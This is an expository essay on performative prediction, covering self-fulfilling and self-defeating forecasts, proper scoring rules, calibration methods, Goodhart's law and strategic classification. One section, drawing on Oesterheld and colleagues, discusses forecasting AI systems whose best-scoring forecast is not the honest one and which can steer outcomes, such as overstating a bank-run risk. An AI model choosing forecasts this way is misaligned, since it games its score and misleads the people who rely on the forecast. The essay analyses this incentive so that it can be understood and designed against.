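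Large jumps in the reaction function are a more serious problem. In 1994 the economist W. Brian Arthur described a bar in Santa Fe, the El Farol, that people enjoy unless it is crowded. Suppose 100 regulars each want to go only if fewer than 60 of them will be there. If they all believe a forecast of 40, all 100 go, and if they all believe a forecast of 80, nobody does. The reaction function drops from 1 to 0 at the threshold, so no forecast equals the attendance it causes. Arthur concluded that the regulars had no correct model of attendance available and would have to rely on rules of thumb.

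Böhm (2015), in *The El Farol Problem Revisited*, disagrees. When the forecast is exactly at the threshold, every regular is indifferent between going and staying at home. If about 60 happen to go, the forecast is wrong by no more than one person. This seems fragile, since indifferent people have no particular reason to split 60 to 40. Böhm shows, however, that they could do so on average if they chose at random with the right probabilities. He also considers regulars who dislike an empty bar as much as a packed one. A forecast that nobody will come is then exactly right, because it keeps everyone at home, but this is the outcome they like least.

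Arthur's problem also becomes much milder if the regulars tolerate different crowd sizes. Suppose one person tolerates a crowd of only 1, another a crowd of 2, and so on up to 100. If the forecast is 50, the 50 people who tolerate a bigger crowd will go, and the forecast comes true. Real crowds are probably more like this than like 100 identical people. Where a small change in the forecast does make the reaction jump, Perdomo shows that a forecaster can still stay calibrated by choosing its forecasts partly at random.

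Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found a limit that may matter more for economists. In a general model of exchange where traders face uncertainty, there may be no statistically correct public forecast unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved. This doesn't contradict the 1954 theorem. A forecast based on detailed data may also reveal some of that data to traders, and a simple function from one forecast to one price doesn't capture this effect.

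### When several forecasts would come true

The theorem guarantees at least one fixed point, but there may be more. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, imagine a newspaper that forecasts the probability p of a run on a bank. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, and the actual probability becomes

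g(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

The term after the first p is zero at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9, so forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all correct once published. However, the 60% forecast is unstable. If the newspaper publishes 50%, the actual probability is 47.6%, and if it keeps correcting its forecast, it will end up at 10%. If it starts at 70%, the actual probability is 71.8%, and the corrections lead to 90%.

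An honest newspaper could therefore publish either 10% or 90% and be right. In effect it is choosing how likely the run will be, and accuracy gives it no reason to prefer the lower number, though the depositors would strongly prefer it. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that one might use such a forecaster only where there is a single fixed point and it is desirable.

Palacio-Vera extends this to agents he calls "trackers", who do whatever they expect most others to do. If every depositor is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, any forecast of how many will keep their money in the bank comes true. A secret forecast could easily be wrong, because the outcome would depend on whatever the depositors happened to expect.

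Partial belief removes this freedom. He gives the example of a forecaster who announces 7/8, knowing that the outcome will be half of whatever number it announces. The public forecast is false, but the forecaster can privately predict 7/16 and be right. Palacio-Vera infers that no public forecast could be correct in such a case. But a forecast of zero would be correct, since half of zero is zero. Zero is therefore a fixed point, although a bank is unlikely to want to publish that forecast.

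### Rewarding honest forecasts

Even a forecaster that knows the fixed point may do better by publishing something else. This depends on how its employer rewards it. A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. A common one is the quadratic penalty, which is (1 − p)² if the event happens and p² if it doesn't. If the true probability is q, the expected penalty works out as

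(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the forecaster's error. The term q(1 − q) measures how uncertain the event is, and is largest when q is 50%. Normally the forecaster can't change q, so it does best by setting p equal to q. But if q = g(p), it can also lower its penalty by choosing a p that makes the event less uncertain. A reader commenting on *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, an online post about this result, describes the forecaster as earning points both for accuracy and for making the outcome more predictable.

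The conflict can be so severe that a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by announcing that an uncertain event is certain. Let p now be the probability that Brown wins, and suppose again that g(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. The honest forecast is 60%, with an expected penalty of 0.24. If the forecaster instead announces that Brown is certain to win, her chance rises to 80% and the expected penalty falls to 0.20. In the bank example, the two better honest forecasts, 10% and 90%, each have an expected penalty of 0.09. The newspaper gets the lowest expected penalty, 0.054, by announcing that a run is certain, which makes the actual probability 94.6%. The scoring rule was designed to reward honesty, but here it gives the newspaper a reason to overstate the danger and bring on a run.

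Changing the scoring rule does not remove the problem. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that for every strictly proper rule (one under which only the honest report is best when forecasts have no influence), some reaction functions have a single fixed point that is not the best-scoring forecast. They also show that, under fairly mild conditions, the best-scoring forecast for a randomly drawn smooth reaction function is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of 0 or 1.

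If there are only two possible outcomes, an employer who knows a limit on how strongly the outcome can respond to the forecast can design a scoring rule that brings the best-scoring forecast as close to honest as the employer likes. The drawback is that the reward for accuracy varies enormously with the probability. A human forecaster might earn millions of dollars for accuracy near 2/3 and a few cents near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that achieves this closeness has the same kind of defect. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast arbitrarily close to an honest one.

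To see how large the gap might be, they simulated forecasts of five outcomes under the quadratic rule. They drew 1,000 random linear reaction functions and got results for 948. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100. Distance here is the square root of the summed squared differences, so a forecast 7 percentage points too high on one outcome and 7 too low on another is off by about 0.1. These functions can give the forecaster a lot of influence, so the average is a poor guide to the gap for forecasters whom people mostly ignore.

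Oesterheld and colleagues are interested in AI systems that only answer questions, but the argument applies equally to a human forecaster who wants a good score and understands how people will react to the forecast. It doesn't apply to one who treats the probabilities as given and tries to match them. Treutlein and Hudson show that such a forecaster can only settle on a fixed point. If there are several, the one it reaches depends on where it started, and it doesn't choose among them to improve its score. They get nearly the same result for a prediction market whose forecast is a weighted average of its traders' forecasts. If each trader has little weight, no trader gains much by trying to change the outcome, and the market's forecast ends up close to a fixed point.

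### Do election forecasts change elections?

How much these results matter in practice depends on how strongly people react to forecasts. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) tested how people react to the election forecasts on American news sites, which often give a candidate's chance of winning instead of a share of the vote. In their survey experiment, a candidate forecast to get 55% of the vote had an 87% chance of winning.

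In one experiment, 4,151 people saw a randomly varied forecast for a made-up Senate race. Those who read that the candidate would get 55% of the vote expected her to get 56.5% on average, while those who read that she had an 87% chance of winning expected her to get 64.6%. But when asked how likely she was to win, the second group answered 69.9% on average, well below the 87% they had just read. These readers overestimated her lead but underestimated her chance of winning, so it would be too simple to call them overconfident.

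To see whether this affects turnout, Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a total of 5,845 rounds of a voting game. Players started with $15. In each round the researchers assigned them to one of two teams and showed them a forecast, which was in fact random. Voting cost $1 and supposedly improved the team's chances. Players gained $2 if their team won and lost $2 if it lost. When the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from 50%, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 5.1). At 40 points away it fell by 6.9 points (3.6 to 10.2).

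Forecast vote shares had no detectable effect, but they varied only between 40% and 60%, so the experiment could easily have missed an effect that was just as large per percentage point.

A forecast that lowers turnout can defeat itself if it keeps a larger share of the leader's supporters at home than of the opponent's. If both sides lose the same proportion of their voters, the same side still wins, and the researchers found no evidence that it mattered which team was ahead. But the two sides may not see the same forecasts. Suppose 5,200 people favour Brown and 4,800 favour her opponent, and 60% of each group normally vote. If only Brown's supporters see a forecast that gives her a 90% chance of winning, and their turnout drops by 6.9 percentage points, she loses by about 2,761 votes to 2,880. This is an extreme case, but Westwood and colleagues found that in 2016 the audiences for such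 forecasts leaned towards the Democrats, whose candidate, Hillary Clinton, was the favourite. They think the effect on turnout may have been large enough to matter.

That is possible, but a $1 game leaves out most of the reasons people have for voting, such as a sense of duty. In the survey experiment, about 93% of people said they would vote whichever forecast they saw. Real elections provide better evidence that knowing the likely result can keep people at home. Westwood and colleagues cite a 2015 study of French overseas territories, which found that turnout was 12 percentage points lower when people there voted after the release of exit polls. But an exit poll leaves much less doubt about the winner than a forecast does weeks earlier.

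Other experiments have looked at which side people choose. In *The bandwagon effect in an online experiment with real political organisations* (2021), participants voted on how to divide $1,200 between political groups. Votes for the most popular option rose by 7% on average when participants could see polls, which is a bandwagon effect. But in *The Power of Polls* (2021), Roy, Singh and Fournier described the influence of polls on voting as uncertain when they introduced their own ten experiments in six countries.

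If a forecast has only a small effect on the outcome, ignoring that effect adds little error. Suppose Brown would get 55% of the vote with no forecast or with a forecast of 50%, and each ten points added to the forecast would win her one more point. A forecast of about 55.6% would then come true. That is about half a point more than she would get without a forecast, a difference smaller than the usual error in a poll but larger than the 0.2 points by which Clinton lost Michigan.

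## Staying calibrated when the outcome responds to the forecast

The 1954 theorems are of little use to a forecaster if people's reactions jump as the forecast changes, or if the forecaster doesn't know how people will react. One that forecasts every day could still aim for calibration. But in 1985 the statisticians Philip Dawid and David Oakes showed that a forecaster that never chooses at random cannot achieve it in some imaginary worlds.

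### Rain whenever the forecast is below 50%

*Defensive Forecasting* (Vovk, Takemura and Shafer, 2018) describes Dawid's world, where the weather is counterpredictive, like Ismael's box with two lights. It rains whenever the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. It rains on every day with a forecast of 30%, for example, and on none with a forecast of 80%, so every stated probability is at least 50 percentage points from the actual frequency. Experience doesn't help, because the same rule applies to any forecast based on it.

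*Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (Oakes, 1985) uses a world that is partly random. After a forecast of 50% or less, the chance of rain is 50 points higher than the forecast. After a forecast above 50%, the chance is 100% minus the forecast. So a forecast of 30% leads to an 80% chance of rain, and a forecast of 70% leads to a 30% chance. This reaction function has no fixed point.

Oakes was answering a question that Dawid had raised in 1982. Dawid had proved that forecasters who consistently follow the rules of probability must be certain that they will be calibrated in the long run. He doubted that any set of starting beliefs could guarantee calibration for every possible sequence of weather, but he left the question open. Oakes showed that none could, because one can define weather like his for any set of starting beliefs.

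Forecasts don't affect the weather. But a method that would stay calibrated even if the weather were chosen to make it fail would also stay calibrated when people react to its forecasts.

### Choosing the forecast at random

*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) treats forecasting as a game against Nature, who chooses the weather. Nature can keep the forecaster from being calibrated if the forecaster can't randomise, but a forecaster that can randomise can bring its stated probabilities as close as it likes to the observed frequencies in the long run, whatever Nature does.

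Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give a short proof that a forecaster can stay approximately calibrated without knowing Nature's plan. Suppose first that Nature has to announce its plan, including the odds of any random choices. The forecaster then knows the chance of rain each day and can announce it, rounded to a convenient number. Its only systematic error comes from rounding. By the minimax theorem, in a finite game where one player's gain is the other's loss, it makes no difference which player has to reveal its random strategy first. So the forecaster must also have a random strategy that does as well without knowing Nature's plan. The proof doesn't identify this strategy. Even with only ten days and eleven permitted forecasts (0%, 10% and so on), the forecaster has 11^1,023 fixed plans to choose among at random.

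*Forecast-Hedging and Calibration* (Foster and Hart, 2021) gives a much simpler method. For each probability it has forecast, the forecaster records how many more rainy days there were than that probability implied. Suppose it has said 40% on 20 days and it rained on 11 of them instead of 8, a gap of +3. It has also said 50% on 20 days and it rained on 9 instead of 10, a gap of −1. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/4 and 50% with probability 3/4, so the gaps cancel when weighted by these probabilities.

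If it rains, a forecast of 40% widens the gap at 40%, while a forecast of 50% narrows the gap at 50%. If it stays dry, the effects are reversed. With these probabilities, the expected widening and narrowing almost cancel whatever the weather, and a finer grid of forecasts makes the remaining difference smaller.

The method works only if Nature chooses the weather without knowing which number the forecaster has drawn. Nature may know the whole history, the method and the probabilities of 1/4 and 3/4. *Faster online calibration without randomization* (Gupta and Ramdas, 2022) describes the usual opponent as one that sees everything the forecaster does except its randomisation. If Nature also saw the draw, it could send rain after 40% and a dry day after 50%, and the gap would grow at whichever number the forecaster announced.

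Foster and Vohra's theorem therefore covers agents that know how their predictor works, as long as they act without hearing the prediction. Wheat growers and voters hear the forecast first, so randomising in this way doesn't guarantee that a public forecast stays calibrated.

The theorem also means that calibration is poor evidence of expertise, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. Foster and Vohra report a more general result by the economist Alvaro Sandroni. Suppose a test ends after a finite number of days and very probably passes anyone who knows the true probabilities. Then a forecaster who knows the test but nothing about the weather can pass with the same high probability by randomising their forecasts.

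### Tests that blur nearby forecasts

A public forecaster can aim for a slightly weaker kind of calibration, which Foster and Hart call continuous calibration. The usual definition counts forecasts of 49.9% and 50% separately, although they are almost the same. Continuous calibration instead counts each forecast partly towards several neighbouring categories, and its share in each changes gradually as the forecast changes. A forecaster can achieve this without randomising. An opponent who knows the method could then calculate the forecast anyway, so it doesn't matter if the forecast leaks before the outcome.

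Foster and Hart argue that this weaker standard does users very little harm. People who take an umbrella when the chance of rain is above 50% lose almost nothing by making the wrong choice at 49.9%. This is plausible for people who use the forecast to make decisions, although they may still react abruptly at 50%.

Vovk and colleagues had proposed a similar approach, defensive forecasting, in 2005. In their version, a sceptic bets against the forecaster. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake S(p) for every possible forecast p, and then wins S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't. A negative stake is a bet against rain. If the stake changes continuously with p, the forecaster can always prevent the sceptic from making money:

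- If the stake is zero at some forecast, announce that forecast.
- If the stake is always positive, announce 100%.
- If the stake is always negative, announce 0%.

In Dawid's world, a defensive forecaster's forecasts approach 50%. It still rains after every forecast just below 50% and never after the others, but a continuous test can't separate 49.999% from 50%. Vovk and colleagues point out that an observer who can read the forecasts only to a limited precision can't tell the two apart either.

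The forecaster could pass the stricter test by rounding these forecasts at random. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) describes a method that would, for example, turn 87.5% into 85% or 90% with equal probability. But the forecaster would then have to keep the draw secret again.

### Perdomo's theorem

Perdomo uses defensive forecasting to show that a forecaster can stay calibrated without knowing how people react to its forecasts, even if they react abruptly. Suppose a clinic forecasts each patient's chance of heart disease. Let x be the patient's features, such as age and smoking history, p the forecast, and y the outcome (1 for disease, 0 for none). The forecast may change the patient's habits or treatment, and the chance of disease can depend on x and p in any way.

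The model assumes that the forecast can't change the features. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2023) introduced this restriction, which excludes people who change their features to get a better prediction. The model also assumes that one patient's forecast doesn't affect another patient's outcome.

Perdomo calls a forecaster performatively multicalibrated, to within ε, for a collection C of tests if

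|E[c(x, p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε for every test c in C.

E is the average over patients, forecasts and outcomes, and each test c is a way of weighting the cases. If c is always 1, the test compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of disease. Perdomo says this is the guarantee that the 1954 papers considered. If c is 1 for smokers and 0 for everyone else, the test checks only the forecasts for smokers. A test can also give most weight to forecasts near 70% and check whether about 70% of those patients fall ill.

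When outcomes are yes or no, this is equivalent to saying that if you replaced each real outcome with a coin toss weighted according to the forecast, no corresponding test could tell the two sets of outcomes apart by more than ε. Someone who saw only the records might think the clinic was an excellent forecaster whose forecasts had no influence.

The choice of ε matters for small groups. If smokers were 1% of patients, the forecasts for them could all be completely wrong and the error on their test would still be at most 0.01.

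Perdomo's method has three steps:

1. Start with a forecasting method that doesn't randomise and passes the tests in the long run even if an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome.
2. Use it on n patients, one after another, so that it can correct its errors as it goes. Patients who react to their forecasts are just one kind of opponent, so the guarantee covers them.
3. Save the n forecasting rules that the method used along the way. For each new patient, pick one of these rules at random and apply it.

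The new patient can safely see the resulting forecast, because the clinic's records already include the reactions of earlier patients who saw theirs.

If C contains a finite number |C| of tests that are continuous in p, then with probability at least 1 − δ the error on every test is at most

√(|C|/n) + 4√((ln|C| + ln(1/δ))/n).

With ten tests and δ = 5%, the limit is about 0.12 for 10,000 patients and 0.012 for a million, because both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n. No method can improve on this rate in general, since even the error in estimating a coin's bias from n tosses shrinks at this rate.

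The theorem requires the tests, but not the reaction, to be continuous in the forecast. In Perdomo's example, school counsellors give extra attention to students whose predicted chances fall below a fixed threshold, so the outcome may jump at that threshold. Simon needed voters to react continuously.

The forecaster also doesn't need to know the reaction function, which was the main practical difficulty with the 1954 approach. But the forecaster does need thousands of similar cases, so the theorem is little help to a newspaper forecasting one election. The saved rules also depend on patients reacting as they did before. If their reactions might change, the clinic would have to keep running the original method and correcting it.

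### One step of K29

For the forecasting method in step 1, Perdomo uses K29, an algorithm by Vovk and colleagues. K29 needs a kernel, which is a measure of how similar two cases are. Leaving out the features, let the similarity of two forecasts p and q be 1 − |p − q|. Suppose the forecaster has said 30% on a day when it rained, an error of +0.7, and 60% on a day when it stayed dry, an error of −0.6. For each possible new forecast p, K29 adds up the past errors, giving more weight to those from similar forecasts:

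S(p) = 0.7(1 − |p − 0.3|) − 0.6(1 − |p − 0.6|).

It then chooses the forecast as follows:

1. Calculate S(1), which is −0.15. If it were zero or positive, K29 would forecast 100%.
2. Calculate S(0), which is 0.25. If it were zero or negative, K29 would forecast 0%.
3. Since S is positive at 0 and negative at 1, it must be zero somewhere in between. K29 finds this point by repeatedly halving the interval, and forecasts about 51.5%.

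At 51.5%, the weighted past errors cancel. Each new error is like a step, at most one unit long, added to the total of the past errors. K29 chooses the forecast so that the step is at right angles to that total or points partly back towards the start. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared length of the total then grows by at most 1 per step, so after n steps the total is at most √n units long and the average error is at most 1/√n.

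Perdomo and Recht describe this as correcting past mistakes, not trying to see into the future. If the only test is whether the average forecast matches the overall frequency, a forecaster can pass by forecasting 0% on the first day and then always predicting the previous day's weather. In Dawid's world, the forecasts would alternate between 0% on wet days and 100% on dry days. The average forecast and the frequency of rain would both be about 50%, even though every forecast was as wrong as possible. The forecaster would fail a test that gave more weight to high forecasts.

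### Calibrated but inaccurate

Passing every continuous test still doesn't make a forecaster accurate. In Perdomo's counterexample there are no features, and a forecast p leads to the event with probability

- g(p) = p + 0.01 if p is 0.5 or less;
- g(p) = p − 0.01 if p is more than 0.5.

| Forecast | Probability of the event | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 0.01 |
| 25% | 26% | 0.19 |
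| 50% | 51% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 74% | 0.19 |
| 100% | 99% | 0.01 |

Suppose a forecaster says 50% half the time and 50.1% the other half. The event then happens 51% of the time after the lower forecast and 49.1% of the time after the higher one. Each forecast is wrong by one percentage point, but the errors cancel, so the average forecast and the overall frequency are both 50.05%.

If the higher forecast is 0.5 + α, the error on a test c is

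0.005 × (c(0.5) − c(0.5 + α)).

For any continuous test, the forecaster can bring this as close to zero as it likes by making α small enough. A steeper test needs a smaller α because c changes more between the two forecasts.

A discontinuous test detects the mixture. Let c be 1 for forecasts up to 50% and 0 for higher ones. Then the error is 0.005 however small α is, because the test includes only the lower forecast, after which the event happens one percentage point too often. It would take about 10,000 forecasts of 50% for this difference to reach two standard errors.

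The mixture's squared error is about 0.25, the same as the variance of the outcome, so the forecasts explain none of the variation. No single forecast does noticeably worse. Always forecasting 0%, or always forecasting 100%, would have given a squared error of 0.01. Either forecast would have been wrong by one percentage point but would have made the event much easier to predict.

Calibration can also favour a less useful forecaster when the forecasts don't influence the outcome. Foster and Vohra give an example in which dry and rainy days alternate. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance of rain every day is calibrated, with a squared error of 0.25. One who says 10% before dry days and 90% before rainy days isn't calibrated, but has a squared error of 0.01.

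### Stability and optimality

A forecaster is performatively stable if none of its rivals would have had a lower error on the outcomes that followed the forecaster's own forecasts. In Perdomo's example, the mixture is stable because the event happened about half the time. On those outcomes, a forecast of 0% every day would have had a squared error of about 0.5, twice the mixture's.

But if the forecaster had published 0%, the event would have happened only 1% of the time. A forecaster is performatively optimal if no rival has lower error when each is judged on the outcomes its own forecasts would cause. Forecasts of 0% and 100% are optimal here, and the mixture is close to the worst choice.

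Perdomo proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, a forecaster that passes a set of calibration tests to within ε is also stable to within 2ε. The tests weight each case by the forecast minus one half, and by each rival's forecast minus one half. He concludes that calibration methods of this kind naturally lead to stability rather than optimality.

Correcting errors can therefore make a forecaster less accurate. Suppose it starts with the optimal forecast of 0% and finds that the event happens 1% of the time. On those records, a forecast of 1% would reduce the squared error from 0.0100 to 0.0099. But when the forecaster publishes 1%, the event happens 2% of the time and the squared error rises to 0.0197. It then corrects its forecast to 2%, then 3%, and so on. Each correction would have reduced the squared error on the latest records, but after fifty of them the forecast reaches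 50%, and it then alternates between 50% and 51%.

As with the bank run forecasts, accuracy alone gives even an optimal forecaster no reason to choose 0% over 100%, though the event might be something harmful, like heart disease. Kim and Perdomo distinguish forecasting outcomes accurately from steering people towards better ones. If a school correctly predicts that a student is likely to drop out, and extra help then enables the student to graduate, the prediction will look wrong even though it served its purpose.

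Kim and Perdomo's solution is to learn how outcomes depend on both a person's features and the decision made about that person. A school could then use the same model to find the best decision for accuracy, graduation rates or some balance of the two. To collect the data, however, the school would have to make some decisions at random, such as which students get extra help.

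## Agents that manipulate the signals a predictor relies on

People who know which signals a predictor uses can often change them, whereas Perdomo's model assumes that a forecast can't change the features it is based on. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that wants to admit children who will do well. Success at school correlates with the number of books in the parents' home, so the school could use that number as a signal. But books are cheap, and parents who hear about the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. This makes the signal less reliable without improving their children's prospects.

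### Goodhart's law and the Lucas critique

Economists met this problem in monetary policy. In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. *Problems of Monetary Management* (Goodhart, 1984) calls the experience that followed "troublesome and at times unhappy". Central banks in several countries were trying to steer some measure of the money supply, such as the total of cash and bank deposits, because it had moved predictably with things they cared about, such as spending and prices.

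In a recollection reposted online as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart says that one might have expected these relationships to weaken in 1973–74, with an oil shock, high inflation and a property boom and bust. But he was struck that the worst breakdowns seemed to affect the measures the authorities had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he remarked that any pattern found in past data tends to break down once the authorities put pressure on it "for control purposes". He called this "Goodhart's law" as a throwaway joke. Such a breakdown can happen when banks and their customers move money into forms that the official measure leaves out, so the measure falls while spending continues as before.

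In 1976 another economist, Robert Lucas, criticised the models that governments used to compare policies. Economists estimated these models from people's behaviour under past policies, but that behaviour depended partly on what people expected the government to do. Suppose, for example, that

unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation),

with everything in per cent. For years inflation averages 2%, and people expect 2%. In the odd year when it reaches 4%, unemployment falls to 5%. A government that studies these records may conclude that it can keep unemployment at 5% by keeping inflation at 4%. But once people know about the policy, they expect 4%, and unemployment goes back to 6%. The records were accurate, and nobody in this example wants to mislead the government. People just use what they know about its policy when they set wages and prices.

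### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018), Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways that relying on a measure can destroy its relationship with the goal it stands for. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the first with a basketball team that picks players by height, and the same example can be used for the other three.

- **Regressional:** Height is an imperfect guide to skill, so a team that picks the tallest candidates will find that they are less exceptional as players than as tall people.
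- **Extremal:** The usual relationship doesn't hold at extreme values. Someone 2.7 metres tall probably has a growth disorder and may find it hard to run.
- **Causal:** The team itself changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal, for example by giving its players thick-soled shoes.
- **Adversarial:** An agent with different goals causes the breakdown. Candidates who know that the scouts measure height put lifts in their own shoes.

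Only the adversarial kind requires an agent that knows something about its predictor. The agent only needs to know which signal the predictor relies on, as with the students who work on their grades. The causal kind sometimes involves such an agent too. In the inflation example, the government's policy ends the relationship only because people know about it.

The kind of Goodhart effect can be hard to identify from the results. If central banks chose the measures that had tracked spending most closely in the past, some of that fit was probably luck, and it would have weakened most for those measures even if nobody had reacted. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that the regressional kind doesn't seem to be what the original law was about. That is probably true of what Goodhart had in mind, but the regressional kind is still worth ruling out before blaming anyone for gaming a measure.

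*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the strength of Goodhart's law depends on how the gap between the measure and the goal varies. If the gap has a long-tailed distribution, so that very large gaps occasionally occur, the highest scores may come mostly from those gaps. The paper calls the law weak if pushing the measure too far is useless for the goal and strong if it harms the goal, and neither form requires an agent that reacts to the measure.

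### A game with a published rule

Hardt and colleagues named the adversarial case "strategic classification," the term computer scientists now use. They describe it as a game between Jury, the predictor, and Contestant, which stands for all the agents.

1. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects each agent according to its features.
2. Contestant sees the rule and decides, for each agent, whether to change the features. Changes have a cost, which both players know.
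3. Jury applies the rule to the changed features. It wants as many results as possible to be right for the agents' original features.

Jury can work out how Contestant will respond to each rule, so it should choose the rule that will be most accurate once Contestant has responded.

Suppose 100 people have scores, one at each score from 0 to 99, and those scoring at least 50 are qualified. Passing gives each person a benefit of 1, and each point they add to their score reduces that benefit by 0.1, so nobody will add more than ten points. (People who would just break even also raise their scores.) If the cut-off is 50, everyone who starts at 40 or above passes, including ten unqualified people. Jury, the player that sets the cut-off, can correct this by moving it to 60, so that only the 50 qualified people pass.

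| Original score | Cut-off 50 | Cut-off 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 0–39 | Fail | Fail |
| 40–49 (unqualified) | Buy 1 to 10 points and pass | Fail |
| 50–59 (qualified) | Pass without paying | Buy 1 to 10 points and pass |
| 60–99 (qualified) | Pass without paying | Pass without paying |

With a cut-off of 60, Jury gets all 100 cases right, although everyone knows the rule and tries to exploit it. People with 50 to 59 points, who used to pass without doing anything, now pay a total of 5.5 to pass. The person with exactly 50 points pays 1 for a pass worth 1, and so gains nothing from being qualified. With the lower cut-off, the ten unqualified people also paid a total of 5.5. The higher cut-off therefore makes Jury more accurate but doesn't reduce the total that people spend on changing their scores.

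*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points to earlier research on this "social burden" on qualified people, and on groups whose costs differ. Suppose a second group of 100 people has the same range of scores, but each added point costs them 0.2, so they can add only five. A cut-off of 60 rejects the five qualified people in this group with 50 to 54 points. A cut-off of 55 is right for the second group but accepts five unqualified people from the first. Every whole-number cut-off from 55 to 60 misclassifies five people, and Jury can only choose how to divide these errors between the groups.

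With many features, the best rule can be hard to find. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes close to the best possible accuracy for certain kinds of costs, including cases like the bookshelves, where moving from 50 books to 100 costs the price of 50 books. They prove that for costs in general, even finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, so no fast method exists unless P = NP. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to local optima, which are rules that no small change would improve. No fast method can find a local optimum in every case unless a whole class of local-search problems can be solved quickly.

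### Correcting the rule afterwards

Many organisations re-estimate their rule from recent records instead of trying to foresee manipulation. Suppose Jury starts with a cut-off of 50 and later learns who was qualified. Eleven people now have exactly 50 points, and ten of them are unqualified, so Jury raises the cut-off to 51. The people with 41 to 50 points then buy enough points to reach 51. Nine of the eleven people now at 51 are unqualified, so Jury raises the cut-off again. When it reaches 55, only five of the eleven are unqualified, and no other cut-off would do better on those records, so Jury stops. This rule is performatively stable, but it still passes five unqualified people, whereas a cut-off of 60 would have passed none.

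Re-estimation may also never converge. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) simulates a policymaker who grants each person an amount based on three features. In the original data, the first feature matters most, with each unit adding 3 to the right amount. It is also the easiest to change, and half the people can change their features ten times as easily as the other half.

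If a feature has weight β in the rule, and changing it by d units takes effort of cd²/2, a person does best by choosing d = β/c. With a weight of 3, people with c = 1 add 3 units and receive 9 more, while people with c = 0.1 add 30 units and receive 90 more. The policymaker could subtract the extra amount if it were the same for everyone, but it varies with how easy each person finds manipulation, which the policymaker doesn't know.

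The standard rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on the original data and about 4,198 once people responded to it. Re-estimating the rule from these responses gave the first feature almost no weight and led to an error of about 1,491. The next round brought back nearly the original rule, and later rounds kept alternating between the two. A rule that allowed for people's responses in advance had an error of 6.86. Björkegren and colleagues chose these numbers to show how harmful manipulation can be, so real gaps may be much smaller.

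### Gaming and real improvement

Judging every result by the agent's original features makes sense for unread books, but not if the points stand for knowledge. A student who studies and goes from 45 points to 50 has become qualified, and Jury is right to pass them. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020), an earlier version of the paper by Björkegren and colleagues, mentions studying for a test as a case outside its model. If all the changes in the 100-person example were of this kind, Jury would be right in every case with either cut-off. But with a cut-off of 60, the ten people who start with 40 to 49 points would give up instead of becoming qualified.

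People can often choose whether to game an evaluation or improve. In *Designing Evaluation Rules That Are Robust to Strategic Behavior*, Kleinberg and Raghavan work out when a rule can lead people to put their effort into improving. They prove that if any reasonable rule can do this, a simple linear one can.

Suppose an hour of study adds one point to a student's homework mark and one to their exam mark, while an hour of copying answers adds two points to the homework mark and none to the exam mark. If homework counts for a share w of the grade and the exam for the rest, an hour of study raises the grade by 1 and an hour of copying raises it by 2w, so students who only want a good grade will study if w is less than a half. Now suppose that copying adds three points an hour to the homework mark, and that cheating in the exam adds three points an hour to the exam mark. To make studying the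 better choice, the school would have to count homework and the exam for less than a third of the grade each, which is impossible because the two shares must add up to one.

Manipulation that doesn't improve anything can still help the predictor if the people who find it easiest are the ones the predictor is looking for. Björkegren and colleagues compare this to Michael Spence's 1973 theory of job-market signalling, in which employers can use a qualification to identify able people because such people get it more easily, even if the course teaches nothing useful.

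### An experiment with phone users in Kenya

Björkegren and colleagues also ran a test with 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi, using a rule that accounts for manipulation. Their app recorded how people used their phones. Some digital lenders in Kenya record the same kind of data to decide who gets a loan, and people were already manipulating them. According to a news report that Björkegren and colleagues quote, one man used 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's method, then took $30,000 in a day.

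Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so they paid participants small rewards. In the first stage, they paid people to change particular behaviours, to find out how easily they could do so. One reward was 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call. The number of texts people sent responded 49 times as strongly to payment as the number of people they called during working hours. A person at the 90th percentile of "gaming ability" found it twice as easy to change their behaviour as a person at the 10th.

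In the second stage, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) if it guessed, for example, that the participant had a high income. The researchers varied two things at random:

- Some payments followed a standard rule, and others followed a "strategy-robust" rule that allowed for manipulation.
- Some participants knew only what the app was trying to guess and how much they could earn. Others also saw the formula in plain words, with a calculator that showed what they would earn for different behaviour.

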